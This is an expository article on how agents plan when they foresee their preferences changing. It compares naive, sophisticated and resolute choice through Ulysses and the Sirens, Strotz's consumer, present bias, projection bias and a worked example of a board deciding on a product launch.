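# Resolute, sophisticated and naive choice when an agent expects its preferences to change

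## What problem does an agent face when it foresees that its preferences will change?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything able to deliberate and act, such as a committee or a company. The theory's basic notion is preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. An agent whose preferences are in good order can rank its options from best to worst.

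Much of the theory deals with a single choice at a single moment, but a plan is a series of choices. An agent that adopts a plan on Monday may have to carry out part of it on Thursday. This usually causes no difficulty, but it becomes a problem when the agent can foresee on Monday that by Thursday it will prefer something it now rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who means to save for retirement but who, as each chance to save comes close, would rather spend the money on one more small indulgence. She must decide whether to adopt the plan that looks best to her today, even though she has good reason to think she will abandon it.

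Theorists have given three answers. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now and assumes that its later self will carry it out. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later self will choose and picks the best option now given that prediction. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out later, even if it would then prefer to do something else. The "earlier self" and "later self" are the same agent or institution before and after its preferences change.

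### Ulysses and the Sirens

The standard illustration comes from book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) is sailing home to Ithaca and must pass the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their island. Circe has warned him that men who come near and hear the song die there, but she has also told him how to hear it and live. Following her advice, he plugs his men's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he longs for more and signals to the men to let him go, but they row harder and tie him tighter. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

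Philosophers have simplified this story into a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has two choice points and no chance events. Ulysses first chooses whether to sail tied to the mast or unrestrained. If he is tied, he makes no further choices and reaches Ithaca with some humiliation. If he is unrestrained, he chooses again within earshot of the island, where he can stay with the Sirens or continue home. Before he sets out, he ranks reaching home without humiliation first, reaching home with humiliation second, and staying on the island last. Once he is within earshot, he will most want to stay.

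Ulysses could physically reach the outcome he likes best, but it depends on a choice he will face later, and by then he will choose differently. His preferences lack what decision theorists call dynamic consistency, the property that a plan judged best at the start is still preferred at each later choice.

A naive Ulysses assumes he can choose any of the three outcomes. He aims to get home without humiliation, so he sails unrestrained and ends up on the island, the outcome he most wanted to avoid.

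A sophisticated Ulysses predicts his later choice and takes it as given when deciding what to do now. He is certain that he would stay with the Sirens if he could, so he can either be tied to the mast or end up on their island, and he chooses the mast. Having himself tied up is a precommitment, an act now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. The usual way to work out such choices is backward induction, which solves a decision tree from its last choice to its first.

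A resolute Ulysses would listen to the Sirens without being tied to the mast, then sail home because that was his plan, even though by then he would rather stay. A man under a spell probably could not do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ulysses does not meet the conditions for resolute choice because of how his attitudes change, and defenders of the approach have typically had in mind agents with unorthodox preferences about risk.

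Most readers think Ulysses did well to have himself tied to the mast, but some philosophers deny that he is a model agent. Although his choice was rational when he made it, the voyage went worse, by his own ranking at the outset, than sailing free and going home would have. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, raises a different worry by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the poem they have plenty of evidence, because the earlier Ulysses had a goddess's warning, gave his orders in advance and told the men that he would later plead with them to disobey. Without the goddess's warning and the bones of the Sirens' victims, the crew would know only that one man wanted two different things at two different times.

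### What counts as a change of preference

People abandon plans for many reasons, and most of these raise no puzzle about rational planning.

The most common reason to change a plan is new information. In an example on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella weighs the value of each outcome by how likely it is. The weather is uncertain, but the walker can expect to care about getting wet as much once outside as before leaving. If the sky clears and the walker leaves the umbrella at home, they do so because they have learned something, not because their preferences have changed. Becoming a parent is different, because it may alter the values the parent later uses to judge the result.

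We can tell a change in preferences from a change in information by asking whether the earlier self would still disagree with the later self if it had all the facts the later self will have. If they would agree, only information has changed, and the original plan could have allowed for it with a clause such as "take the umbrella unless the sky clears". If they would still disagree, no such clause will satisfy both. For example, Ulysses knows before the voyage that the Sirens' song will make him want to stay, and he still does not want to stay.

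Economists and philosophers have disagreed about how much behaviour needs this second kind of explanation. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares models of increasing scope. The narrowest attributes every change of preference to new information. A wider one also allows the agent's prior beliefs to change, and only the widest allows a change in fundamental desires, which do not depend on any further desire. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) describes one way such a change could happen. On this account, every option has many features, but only some of them motivate the agent at a given time. An experience can change which features motivate the agent, and so change how the agent ranks the options, even though the agent has learned nothing about them.

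The story of Ulysses and the Sirens illustrates a change of preference only if the song changes what Ulysses wants, as decision theorists assume in their version. In Homer's text, the Sirens sing beautifully but also claim that "he who listens will go on his way not only charmed, but wiser". A sailor who landed because he believed this would have acted on false information, and his love of home would not have changed.

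A change of circumstances can also end a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of a runner who intends to run five miles tomorrow evening but breaks a leg tomorrow morning. The injury makes the run impossible or much harder, but the runner may still rank the outcomes as before. The economist Robert Strotz excluded both explanations when he brought the problem into modern economics. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he asked whether a consumer who is free to reconsider a spending plan will keep to it even if his expectations about his future desires and means all prove correct. He answered that in general the consumer will not.

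A change of preference differs from weakness of will, or akrasia, which philosophers have traditionally defined as acting freely and intentionally against one's own present judgment of what is best. J. L. Austin's example was a diner at a college high table who takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert that was cut to give each person one. If he thinks, as he takes the second portion, that he ought to leave it, his preference hasn't changed but he fails to act on it. If he has come to think the second portion is worth the disapproval, he has changed his mind and is acting on his new judgment. Ulysses at the mast has also changed his mind. He pulls at the ropes because he now wants to stay.

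This distinction depends on treating preferences as judgments, as most philosophers and decision theorists do. Some economists instead define an agent's preferences by its choices, and by that definition the diner who takes two portions prefers two portions. The philosopher Richard Holton defines weakness of will differently, as the failure to keep a resolution, which is an intention formed specifically to withstand an inclination one expects to feel. Someone whose judgment has shifted can be weak-willed in this sense without acting against any judgment he still holds. Holton's category therefore overlaps with the problem of changing preferences, unlike the traditional category of acting against one's own judgment.

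A plan can also fail when preferences stay the same. Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to a pain-inducing device with 1,001 settings, who earns $10,000 each time he moves up by one. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go one higher, yet he would much rather be at zero than in agony at the top. His preferences are circular from the start, whereas Ulysses has one consistent ranking before the song and another during it, and the two conflict.

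### The staged launch

Preferences about risk can change in the same way as preferences about places. Shefrin (2025) observes that people make contingency plans about the risks they would accept tomorrow, then change their minds as the contingencies play out. He classes both this and procrastination as dynamic inconsistency. The numerical example below illustrates the structure with invented figures in an arbitrary unit.

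A company's board is deciding whether to launch a product. Declining is worth 0, and a limited launch is worth 3. After a limited launch, the board can expand, which brings a further gain of 10 but also carries a 2% chance of losing 300. The board values a risky prospect by multiplying each gain or loss by its probability and adding the results. If it took losses at face value, the risk of loss would count as a loss of 6 (2% of 300).

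Today's board counts losses three times over, so the risk weighs 18 and expansion adds 10 − 18 = −8. It foresees that the board will count losses only once by the time it decides on expansion. The risk will then weigh 6, and expansion will add 10 − 6 = 4.

It can also prevent expansion by adopting a binding lock, which costs 1 and which no later board can undo. Because this cost is certain rather than a risk of loss, both boards count it at face value.

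| Course of action | Value to today's board | Value to the later board |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to launch | 0 | 0 |
| Launch in a limited way, never expand | 3 | 3 |
| Launch in a limited way, then expand | 3 − 8 = −5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Launch in a limited way with a binding lock | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The two boards differ only in risk tolerance, meaning how large a chance of serious loss they will accept for a given gain. For a gain of 10, today's board would accept up to about a 1.1% chance of losing 300, and the later board up to about a 3.3% chance. The actual chance is 2%, so the later board would accept the risk and today's board would not.

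The later board could also decide to expand without any change in its preferences. It might get new information. If tests during the limited launch showed the chance of loss to be 1%, the risk would weigh 9 even with losses counted three times over, expansion would add 1, and today's board would approve of it too. Circumstances might also change. If an insurer offered free cover that cut the possible loss from 300 to 100, the risk would weigh 6 on today's count and expansion would add 4. Or the directors might have a slip of will, in which they still count losses three times over and believe that expansion is a mistake, but vote for it at the end of a long meeting to please an impatient chief executive.

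In the staged launch, the chance stays at 2% and the possible loss at 300, and a later board that expands does so because it thinks expansion is right. The case differs from that of Ulysses because his longing passes once the ship is out of earshot, while nothing in the example brings the board back to its old way of counting.

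## What goes wrong when an agent plans as if it will not change?

A naive board in the staged launch sees that, of its four courses of action, a limited launch with no expansion has the highest value, 3, and votes for it. It doesn't buy the lock, because it sees no reason to pay 1 to prevent something it doesn't intend to do. When the directors meet again after the launch, they now count losses only once, so they expand. Under the board's original preferences, this outcome is worth −5, which is worse than not launching or launching with the lock.

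*Sophisticated present bias*, an online teaching text on behavioural economics, describes this way of planning as forward reasoning. The agent finds the best path by its present preferences, takes the first step, and assumes that it will take the rest. At the next choice, it works out the best path again from its new position, using the preferences it has at that point. If the new path differs from the old one, the agent follows the new one and again assumes that it will keep to it.

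The board correctly judges how much it values each outcome at both meetings. Its mistake is about which outcomes it can reach, since without the lock a limited launch leads to expansion. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) makes the same point about investors: a naive investor values the future exactly as one committed to the plan does, but only the committed investor will carry it out.

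The board may never discover its mistake. The later directors value the outcome at 7, so they may look back on the original plan as timid.

### Strotz's consumer

Strotz studied a consumer who has a fixed stock of wealth to spend between date 0 and date T and who faces no risk. At any date τ, the consumer ranks spending plans by

Φ(τ) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

Here C(t) is consumption at date t, and u is the satisfaction it brings. The discount function λ sets how much that satisfaction counts at date τ, depending on how far t is from τ. Immediate satisfaction has a weight of 1.

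At date 0, the best plan makes the discounted value of a little extra consumption the same at every date, so the consumer gains nothing by moving spending between dates. At a later date, the consumer solves the problem again with the remaining wealth. A given amount of consumption is as satisfying as before, but every remaining date is now closer, so its weight relative to the others may have changed. Strotz drew the resulting behaviour as a chain of arcs, each showing the start of a plan that the consumer then drops for another. A consumer who reconsiders continuously follows each plan only for an instant.

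The consumer will confirm the original plan at every date only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which economists call exponential discounting. Each further year of delay then cuts the weight by the same proportion. Strotz gives the example of a consumer who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. With exponential discounting, 1958 counts k times as much as 1957, and still does when 1957 arrives. With any other discount function, the relative weight of some pair of dates will shift as they approach, and the consumer will want to move spending between them.

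This result concerns discounting that depends on delay. Someone looking forward to birthday champagne on 26 September may give that date extra weight, but the extra weight does not grow as the day approaches, so it gives them no reason to change the plan. In *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, Tyson (2007) states the general condition that plans stay consistent if the weight given at date t to a later date s has the form σ(s)/σ(t), where σ is a function of the calendar date. This allows quite uneven discounting, but exponential discounting is the only kind that meets the condition and depends on delay alone.

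Strotz thought it would be irrational to follow a plan merely because it had once looked best, and he did not consider it irrational to change the plan. The naive consumer, whom he called a "spendthrift", goes wrong by failing to expect the change, and so neither restricts his later choices nor looks for a plan he will actually follow.

### Present bias

Strotz suspected that most people are born with a discount function that overvalues whatever is close at hand, and he heard it in the familiar sentence that begins "I resolve, starting next …". Economists now call this present bias and usually describe it with two numbers. An agent values a stream of satisfactions as

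u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where δ is an ordinary discount for each period of delay and β is a further discount on everything that is not immediate. If β is 1, this is exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the agent is present-biased.

*Sophisticated present bias* gives an example in which β and δ are both 0.95. The agent can have $100 next week or $110 in two weeks, and may reconsider next week. Today the $100 is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 100 = 90.25 and the $110 is worth 0.95 × 0.95² × 110 = 94.31, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. A week later the $100 is immediate and worth 100, while the $110 is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 110 = 99.28, so the agent takes the $100. At first β reduced both sums equally and did not affect the comparison, but a week later it reduced only the $110.

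The agent in this example loses only $10. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows how a naive agent can lose much more by repeating the mistake. In that paper's example, an agent must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The agent has a β of ½ and a δ of 1, so it halves the value of any later film when comparing it with today's.

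On the first Saturday, writing the report would cost 3, while writing it next week seems to cost only 2.5, so the agent goes to the cinema. The comparison is 5 against 4 on the second Saturday and 8 against 6.5 on the third. The agent puts off the report each time, intending to write it the following week, and ends up missing the best of the four films.

### Foreseeing part of the change

Few people are as unaware of themselves as this agent. Many know that they put things off, and a board may know that boards grow bolder. But this knowledge may not be enough, because an agent can foresee that it will change and still underestimate how much. Economists call an agent partially naive if it foresees its own present bias but underestimates it.

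Suppose the person with the report has a β of ½ but expects it to be 0.7 on later Saturdays. They would predict writing the report on the third Saturday if it is still undone, since missing that day's film is a loss of 8 and missing the last one would seem a loss of 0.7 × 13 = 9.1. They would also predict writing it on the second, when the losses to compare are 5 and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. So on the first Saturday they put it off, expecting to write it on the second, and on the second they put it off again, expecting to write it on the third. On the third, their actual β of ½ makes them wait once more. They therefore miss the last film, just as someone who foresaw none of their own impatience would, even though they foresaw a good part of it.

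Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to impatience, such as hunger, habit or ownership. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know which way their tastes will move but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias, because people project their current tastes onto the future. In their model, a person now in state s′ who tries to predict the satisfaction of consuming c in state s arrives at

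(1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

which is a mixture of the true future taste and the present one. If α is 0 the prediction is correct, and if α is 1 the person expects no change at all.

Some of their best evidence comes from an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to be delivered a week later. The researchers asked some workers late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The snack would also arrive at one of these two times.

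| Share choosing an unhealthy snack | Will be hungry at delivery | Will be full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

If the choices of workers who were hungry at both times or full at both times reflect their true tastes, hunger raises the share from 26% to 78%. Full workers choosing for a hungry afternoon allowed for 30 of those 52 points, and hungry workers choosing for a full one allowed for 36. Everyone has long experience of hunger, so inexperience can hardly explain the error.

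Ownership has a similar effect. In the working-paper version (2000), Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which students at Carnegie Mellon University predicted the lowest price they would accept for a mug once they owned it. Their average prediction was $3.73, but when they had the mug they asked for $5.40.

Projection bias and partial naivety are different errors. A partially naive agent has preferences that conflict over time, and it underestimates the conflict. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model of projection bias, the person's true preferences are consistent, and plans change only because the person mispredicted their future tastes. They add that someone may know about the general tendency and still make the error in each particular case. For example, a shopper who knows that hungry people buy too much may still do so when hungry.

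A board with projection bias can go just as wrong as a naive one. Suppose today's board, which counts losses three times, has an α of ½. It expects the later board to count them twice, halfway between its own count of three and the later board's true count of one. By that count, expansion would add 10 − 12 = −2, so the board predicts that its successors will refuse to expand, and it does not use the lock. It would foresee the expansion only if its α were below one third.

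A regrettable choice is not proof of naivety. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) tested whether naive present bias explains why pawnshop borrowers who would not choose a structured repayment schedule still benefit from one, and found no support for it. The pattern across borrowers was the opposite of what naivety would predict, though it was not statistically significant and the measure of present bias relied on hypothetical questions. According to *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), present-biased borrowers can borrow too much and repay too late, by the standard of a self without the bias, even when they correctly predict their own future impatience.

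### When naive choice does little harm

Naive choice has the advantage of not requiring an agent to forecast its own preferences. Such forecasts are hard to make, as the snack and mug experiments show. A board that buys the lock because it wrongly expects to change gets 2 instead of 3. If today's board puts the chance of the change at p, launching is worth 3 − 8p without the lock and 2 with it, so ignoring the change is better when p is below one in eight.

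A naive agent also reconsiders its plan at every step, as an agent should when it learns something, such as that expansion is safer than it had thought.

In a single decision, a small change of preference can do only a little harm. The later board expands only if the weight it gives to losses is below about 1.67. If that weight fell from 3 to 2, the board would keep to the plan and the change would not matter. If it fell from 1.7 to 1.6, the board would abandon the plan, but judged by the old weight, expanding would be only 0.2 worse than keeping to the plan.

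This reassurance fails when an agent can make the same small mistake many times. Suppose the cost of doing an unpleasant task grows by 10% with each week of delay, and the agent has a β of 0.9 and a δ of 1. The cost of doing the task next week always seems to be 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the cost of doing it now, so a naive agent always waits. After 24 weeks the cost is almost ten times what it was. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when costs are immediate and rewards come later, even the slightest present bias can make a naive agent lose as much as the size of the costs and rewards allows.

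They find the opposite for a naive agent when rewards are immediate and any costs come later. A small bias does little harm in this case, because the agent gives in only once. With a free ticket to one of the four films and a β of ½, the naive agent skips the two worst films on the first two Saturdays because it wrongly expects to hold out for the best one. It gives in on the third Saturday and sees the film worth 8.

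### Savers who would behave the same either way

In one well-known case, an agent behaves the same way whether or not it foresees its own change. The economist Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, naive and sophisticated savers with the same discount function spend the same share of their wealth in each period, whatever that function is.

Take a saver with 120 to spend over three years, no interest, a β of ½ and a δ of 1. If satisfaction is logarithmic in spending, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights on the three years, which are 1, ½ and ½. The naive saver therefore spends 60 in the first year and plans to spend 30 in each later year. In the second year, the weights on the remaining years are 1 and ½, so the saver spends 40 and leaves 20 for the third.

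A sophisticated saver knows from the start that their later self will split the remainder into 40 and 20, and still spends 60 in the first year. Because satisfaction is logarithmic, leaving 1% more for later adds the same amount of satisfaction however the later self divides it. The bad division therefore makes the future worse without changing how much is worth leaving.

*Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) extends Pollak's result to a wider family of preferences with a parameter θ, which measures how strongly the saver dislikes uneven spending over time. The logarithmic case is θ = 1. If θ is above 1, the sophisticated saver saves at least as much as the naive one in every period. If θ is below 1, the naive saver saves at least as much. The discount function does not affect this ranking, even though it is the only source of the inconsistency.

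A sophisticated saver expects the later self to divide the money badly, which makes saving less rewarding but also makes extra money more valuable in the poorer years. The second effect is stronger when the saver strongly dislikes uneven spending. In the example with 120, when θ is 2, the naive saver spends 49.7 in the first year and the sophisticated saver spends 49.3. When θ is ½, they spend 80 and 82.8.

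Groneck and colleagues note that published estimates of θ run from about ½ to 2, on both sides of the dividing line. A campaign to make people aware of their inconsistency might therefore lead them to save less. The result holds when investment returns are risky but generally fails with ordinary income risk or borrowing limits. In those cases, the share of wealth that the later self spends depends on how much it inherits, so a sophisticated saver can influence that share by leaving more or less. A naive saver overlooks this opportunity.

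The naive saver changes plans even in the logarithmic case, but *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* explains that the resulting spending is what someone with unchanging preferences would have chosen. In the example, spending 60, 40 and 20 is the best plan for a saver who always weights the three years 3 to 2 to 1, although the saver in the example never held those preferences. An observer who saw only the spending could not tell whether the saver was naive, sophisticated or consistent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) explain in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* that this is difficult because a plan that an agent abandons never appears in what the agent does. Their tests for naivety therefore compare an agent's choices across several sets of options.

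## How does sophisticated choice work, and what does it cost?

Before voting on the launch, a sophisticated board works out what the directors will do at the next meeting. It finds that they will expand, so it rules out "launch in a limited way, never expand" and chooses from the remaining options.

Backward induction turns this reasoning into a procedure for any decision tree with a finite number of choices. The agent starts at the last choice on each branch, predicts what it will pick given the preferences it will have then, and deletes the other options. It then moves back one choice at a time, doing the same with the knowledge of where each option leads, until it reaches the present. Where a chance event lies ahead, the agent keeps every branch and its probability.

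*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) sets out these steps for an agent that must decide when to stop, such as an investor deciding when to sell. At the final date, T, the agent can only stop. At T−1 it compares stopping immediately with stopping at T. At T−2 it takes as given what it will do at T−1 and T.

When preferences change, the agent must work backward from what it predicts its later self will do, ignoring how much that self will like the result. Today's board needs to know that its successors will expand, but it judges the expansion by its own count of losses.

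### Hammond's potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond published a standard example in 1976. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes a person who first decides whether to try an addictive drug. Refusing leads to outcome c. A person who tries it later chooses between stopping while the drug is still harmless (outcome a) and continuing as an addict, with serious damage to health (outcome b). At the start, the person ranks a first, c second and b last. But anyone who tries the drug will become addicted, and an addict prefers b to a.

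The naive person starts taking the drug, intending to stop, but carries on. The sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't stop once they had started, so they compare carrying on with never starting, and refuse the drug. A resolute person would start and then stop in time, despite preferring by then to carry on.

In this example the person's first choice changes their preferences, while the board's preferences change as time passes. Hammond treated both kinds of change together because the planning problem comes from the reversal of preferences, whatever its cause.

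Hammond's abstract, on the University of Warwick's page *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, describes both naive and sophisticated choice as "incoherent" unless they coincide, because the agent's choices will not fit any single ranking of the outcomes. He was therefore not recommending sophisticated choice as a complete answer. In the drug example, suppose a chemist removes the addictive ingredient, so that b is no longer possible. The sophisticated person now takes the drug and reaches a instead of c. Someone who followed one fixed ranking would never switch just because an outcome they were not going to choose had been removed.

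### A game between successive selves

Economists often describe sophisticated choice as a game in which each self is a separate player who controls only the current move. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, call its solution an intra-personal equilibrium, meaning a plan from which no self wants to depart, given what the later selves will do. If û is the plan and x is the situation at date t, the condition is

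û(t, x) ∈ arg maxᵤ J(t, x; u now, û afterwards)

J is the value of a course of action according to the agent's preferences at date t. The formula requires that, at every date and in every situation, the planned move is the best available to the self at that date, given that every later self will follow the plan.

A sophisticated agent's choice can depend on what its later selves would do in situations that never arise. For example, a board may decline to launch because of what its successors would do after a launch. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) treats future selves as "opponents" and calls such a solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the game theorist's term for one in which the players' strategies are in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards.

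Strotz compared a person's successive selves to a family of brothers. The eldest divides the yearly income of an estate, and everyone knows that the eldest surviving brother will die each year. Each head of the family cares about all the brothers but gives them different weights. The present head can put the estate into an irrevocable trust, or he can give his favourites extra now because they will be out of favour later. Strotz concluded that judging what is good for one person over time raises the same difficulties as comparing the welfare of different people.

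### Ties, and plans that do not exist

A single agent with settled preferences can toss a coin when it is indifferent between two options. *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* (2023) points out that ties are harder to deal with when there are other players, who may care how the tie is broken. A sophisticated agent faces this problem because its other selves act as such players. If the later board were going to weight losses by 5/3, the risk would weigh exactly 10, and that board would be indifferent about expanding. Today's board would still care a great deal, because an unlocked launch is worth 3 to it if the later board holds back and −5 if it expands.

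Theorists usually break ties by adding a rule. O'Donoghue and Rabin, for example, assume that a person who is indifferent between doing a task now and waiting does it now, which gives their model a single solution. Such a rule is enough when the number of options is finite. But Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed in 1973 that there may be no best plan when the agent can choose any amount in a continuous range.

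*The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives a four-period version in which satisfaction equals consumption and the agent counts everything after the present at half its value.

- In period 1, the agent picks an amount γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ.
- In period 2, it can consume 0.4 and be sure of 1 in each of the last two periods, or it can consume 1 and face a further choice.
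- In period 3, that further choice is between consuming γ at once, with nothing in period 4, and consuming nothing until period 4, when it gets 1.

Backward induction starts with period 3, where waiting is worth ½. The agent therefore waits if γ is below ½ and takes γ at once if γ is above ½. In period 2, the frugal option is worth 0.4 + ½ × 2 = 1.4. Consuming 1 is worth 1.5 if the agent will then wait, but no more than 1.4 if it will take γ. The agent will therefore be frugal in period 2 only if γ is above ½. In period 1, the agent would like to be frugal in period 2.

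| γ chosen in period 1 | What the agent does in period 2 | Value in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Consumes 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5, if a tie in period 3 leads to waiting | Consumes 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.501 | Consumes 0.4 | 1.699 |
| 0.51 | Consumes 0.4 | 1.69 |
| 0.6 | Consumes 0.4 | 1.6 |

The agent does better the closer γ gets to ½ from above, but at ½ itself the value drops to 1.5. No choice is best, because for any γ above ½, a slightly smaller one that is still above ½ is better.

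Breaking the tie the other way would fix this example, since γ = ½ would then be worth 1.7. But Gul and Pesendorfer note that any rule based only on past consumption has similar problems in other cases. Peleg and Yaari solved this by letting later behaviour depend also on the options the agent had faced earlier. This guarantees that a plan exists, but behaviour often changes abruptly when the options change slightly.

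Real agents choose in dollars or cents, so they always have a best plan, but that plan may still be fragile. If γ had to be a multiple of 0.01, the best choice would be 0.51, and choosing 0.50 instead would leave the agent 0.19 worse off.

### Strotz's two remedies

Strotz described two strategies for someone who has learned to distrust his future behaviour. The first is precommitment, in which he binds himself irrevocably or arranges a penalty for misbehaving. The second is consistent planning, in which he looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

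He and Zhou classify people who precommit as a separate type and use "sophisticated" only for agents that cannot precommit. In a decision tree, however, precommitment is one more option at the first choice, and backward induction shows whether it is worth taking.

Strotz committed himself by taking his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. His other examples were joining the army and Christmas clubs, which are savings schemes with returns so low that they are hard to justify except as commitments. He expected people to regret such commitments later, at least for a while, because a commitment has no purpose if nobody would ever want to escape it.

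Strotz was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes people willing to give something up to keep their options open. The board has the same reason to hesitate, because the lock would prevent an expansion even if new test results showed it to be safe enough by the board's current standards.

A penalty can be more flexible. Suppose the company would have to pay 5 if it expanded. The later board's gain of 4 would become a loss of 1, so it would not expand, and the company would pay nothing. If the penalty cost nothing to arrange, today's board would get the full 3. The later board could still expand if the gain had grown enough to cover the penalty.

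### What the lock is worth

In the original example, the board is certain to become bolder, and its only protection is a lock that lowers its payoff by 1. If no lock were available, the board would decline to launch, because 0 is better than the −5 it would get once its successors expanded. With the lock available, it launches and uses the lock, for a payoff of 2. It does not get the 3 it would have if it launched without the lock and its successors chose not to expand.

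A real board would be less certain of its future. Let q be the probability that its risk tolerance rises as described. With probability 1 − q, the later board still gives losses triple weight and sticks to the plan. An unlocked launch is then worth 3(1 − q) − 5q, or 3 − 8q, and a locked one is worth 2, as in the earlier case for ignoring the change.

| q | Unlocked launch | Best choice if there is a lock | Best choice if there is no lock |
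|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.6 | Launch without it | Launch |
| 0.25 | 1 | Launch with it | Launch |
| 0.5 | −1 | Launch with it | Decline |

The lock is worth using once q is above 1/8. If no lock exists, the board declines once q is above 3/8. The first threshold is low because an unnecessary lock loses only 1, whereas going without a lock that is needed loses 7, the difference between 2 and −5.

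These thresholds make the forecast important. Suppose q is 0.05 but a nervous board believes it is 0.5. If a lock is available, the board accepts 2 instead of 2.6, so the mistake leaves it 0.6 worse off. If no lock is available, it abandons the product and forgoes the whole 2.6.

### Giving up plans that every self would prefer

When the change is certain, the earlier and later boards both value "launch and never expand" at 3, "launch with a lock" at 2 and "decline" at 0. A company that spends money on the lock is protecting itself only from its own directors. If a sophisticated board buys the lock or declines, it ends up with an outcome that both boards consider worse than "launch and never expand", which the company could have reached.

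Today's board foresees that its successors would rather expand than hold back, so it is right not to count on their restraint. The loss comes from treating their behaviour as fixed.

The same caution can make an agent act too soon. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person with a β of ½ must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will bring a later reward of 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday. Writing it means missing televised sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Someone without present bias would choose Saturday, for a net gain of 10.

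The sophisticated person knows that this plan would fail, because on Saturday writing at once would seem worth ½ × 18 − 8 = 1 and waiting until Sunday would seem worth ½ × (18 − 13) = 2.5. So on Friday the real choice is between writing that day and writing on Sunday. Writing on Friday is worth ½ × 12 − 3 = 3 and waiting until Sunday is worth 2.5, so the person gives up Friday's basketball and writes a worse paper. The person therefore works a day earlier than someone with no tendency to put things off.

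### Giving in now because one will give in later

Foresight can also weaken self-control. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a person has a free ticket to one of four films, which show on successive Saturdays and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With a β of ½, a naive person waits until the third Saturday and sees the film worth 8, while a sophisticated person goes on the first Saturday and sees the film worth 3.

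On the third Saturday, this person would take the film worth 8, because the 13 a week later would seem worth only 6.5. On the second, they would therefore be choosing between 5 now and 8 next week, which would seem worth 4, so they would take the 5. On the first, they are therefore choosing between 3 now and 5 next week, which seems worth 2.5, so they take the 3. They don't wait for a better film because they expect to give in before it arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this reasoning to a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Since neither will cooperate in the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

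Even a slight bias can leave a sophisticated agent much worse off than a naive one. Suppose a reward starts at 1 and grows by 10% a week for 24 weeks, and an agent with the same β of 0.9 can take it once. Next week's reward always seems worth 1% less to the agent than this week's. A sophisticated agent knows that it would take the reward next week if it waited, so it takes it immediately and gets 1. A naive agent expects to wait for the full 9.85, but takes the reward one week before the end and gets 8.95.

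Sophistication works much better when the unpleasant part comes first. Suppose a person must miss one of the four films to write a report. A sophisticated person knows on the second Saturday that if they wait until the third, they will put the report off again and miss the film worth 13. That later loss seems like only 6.5 now, but it is still worse than missing the film worth 5, so they write the report that day. A naive person keeps putting it off and misses the best film. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when the unpleasant part is immediate, a sophisticated person always does at least as well as a naive one. A small bias can then do severe harm only to naive people, whereas when the reward is immediate it can do so only to sophisticated people.

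These comparisons need a standard, because the selves disagree about what counts as doing well. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge results from an imaginary date before the first choice, when every period is still in the future and counts equally. But He and Zhou think there is no uniform standard for comparing the types, and warn that a naive strategy is not necessarily worse.

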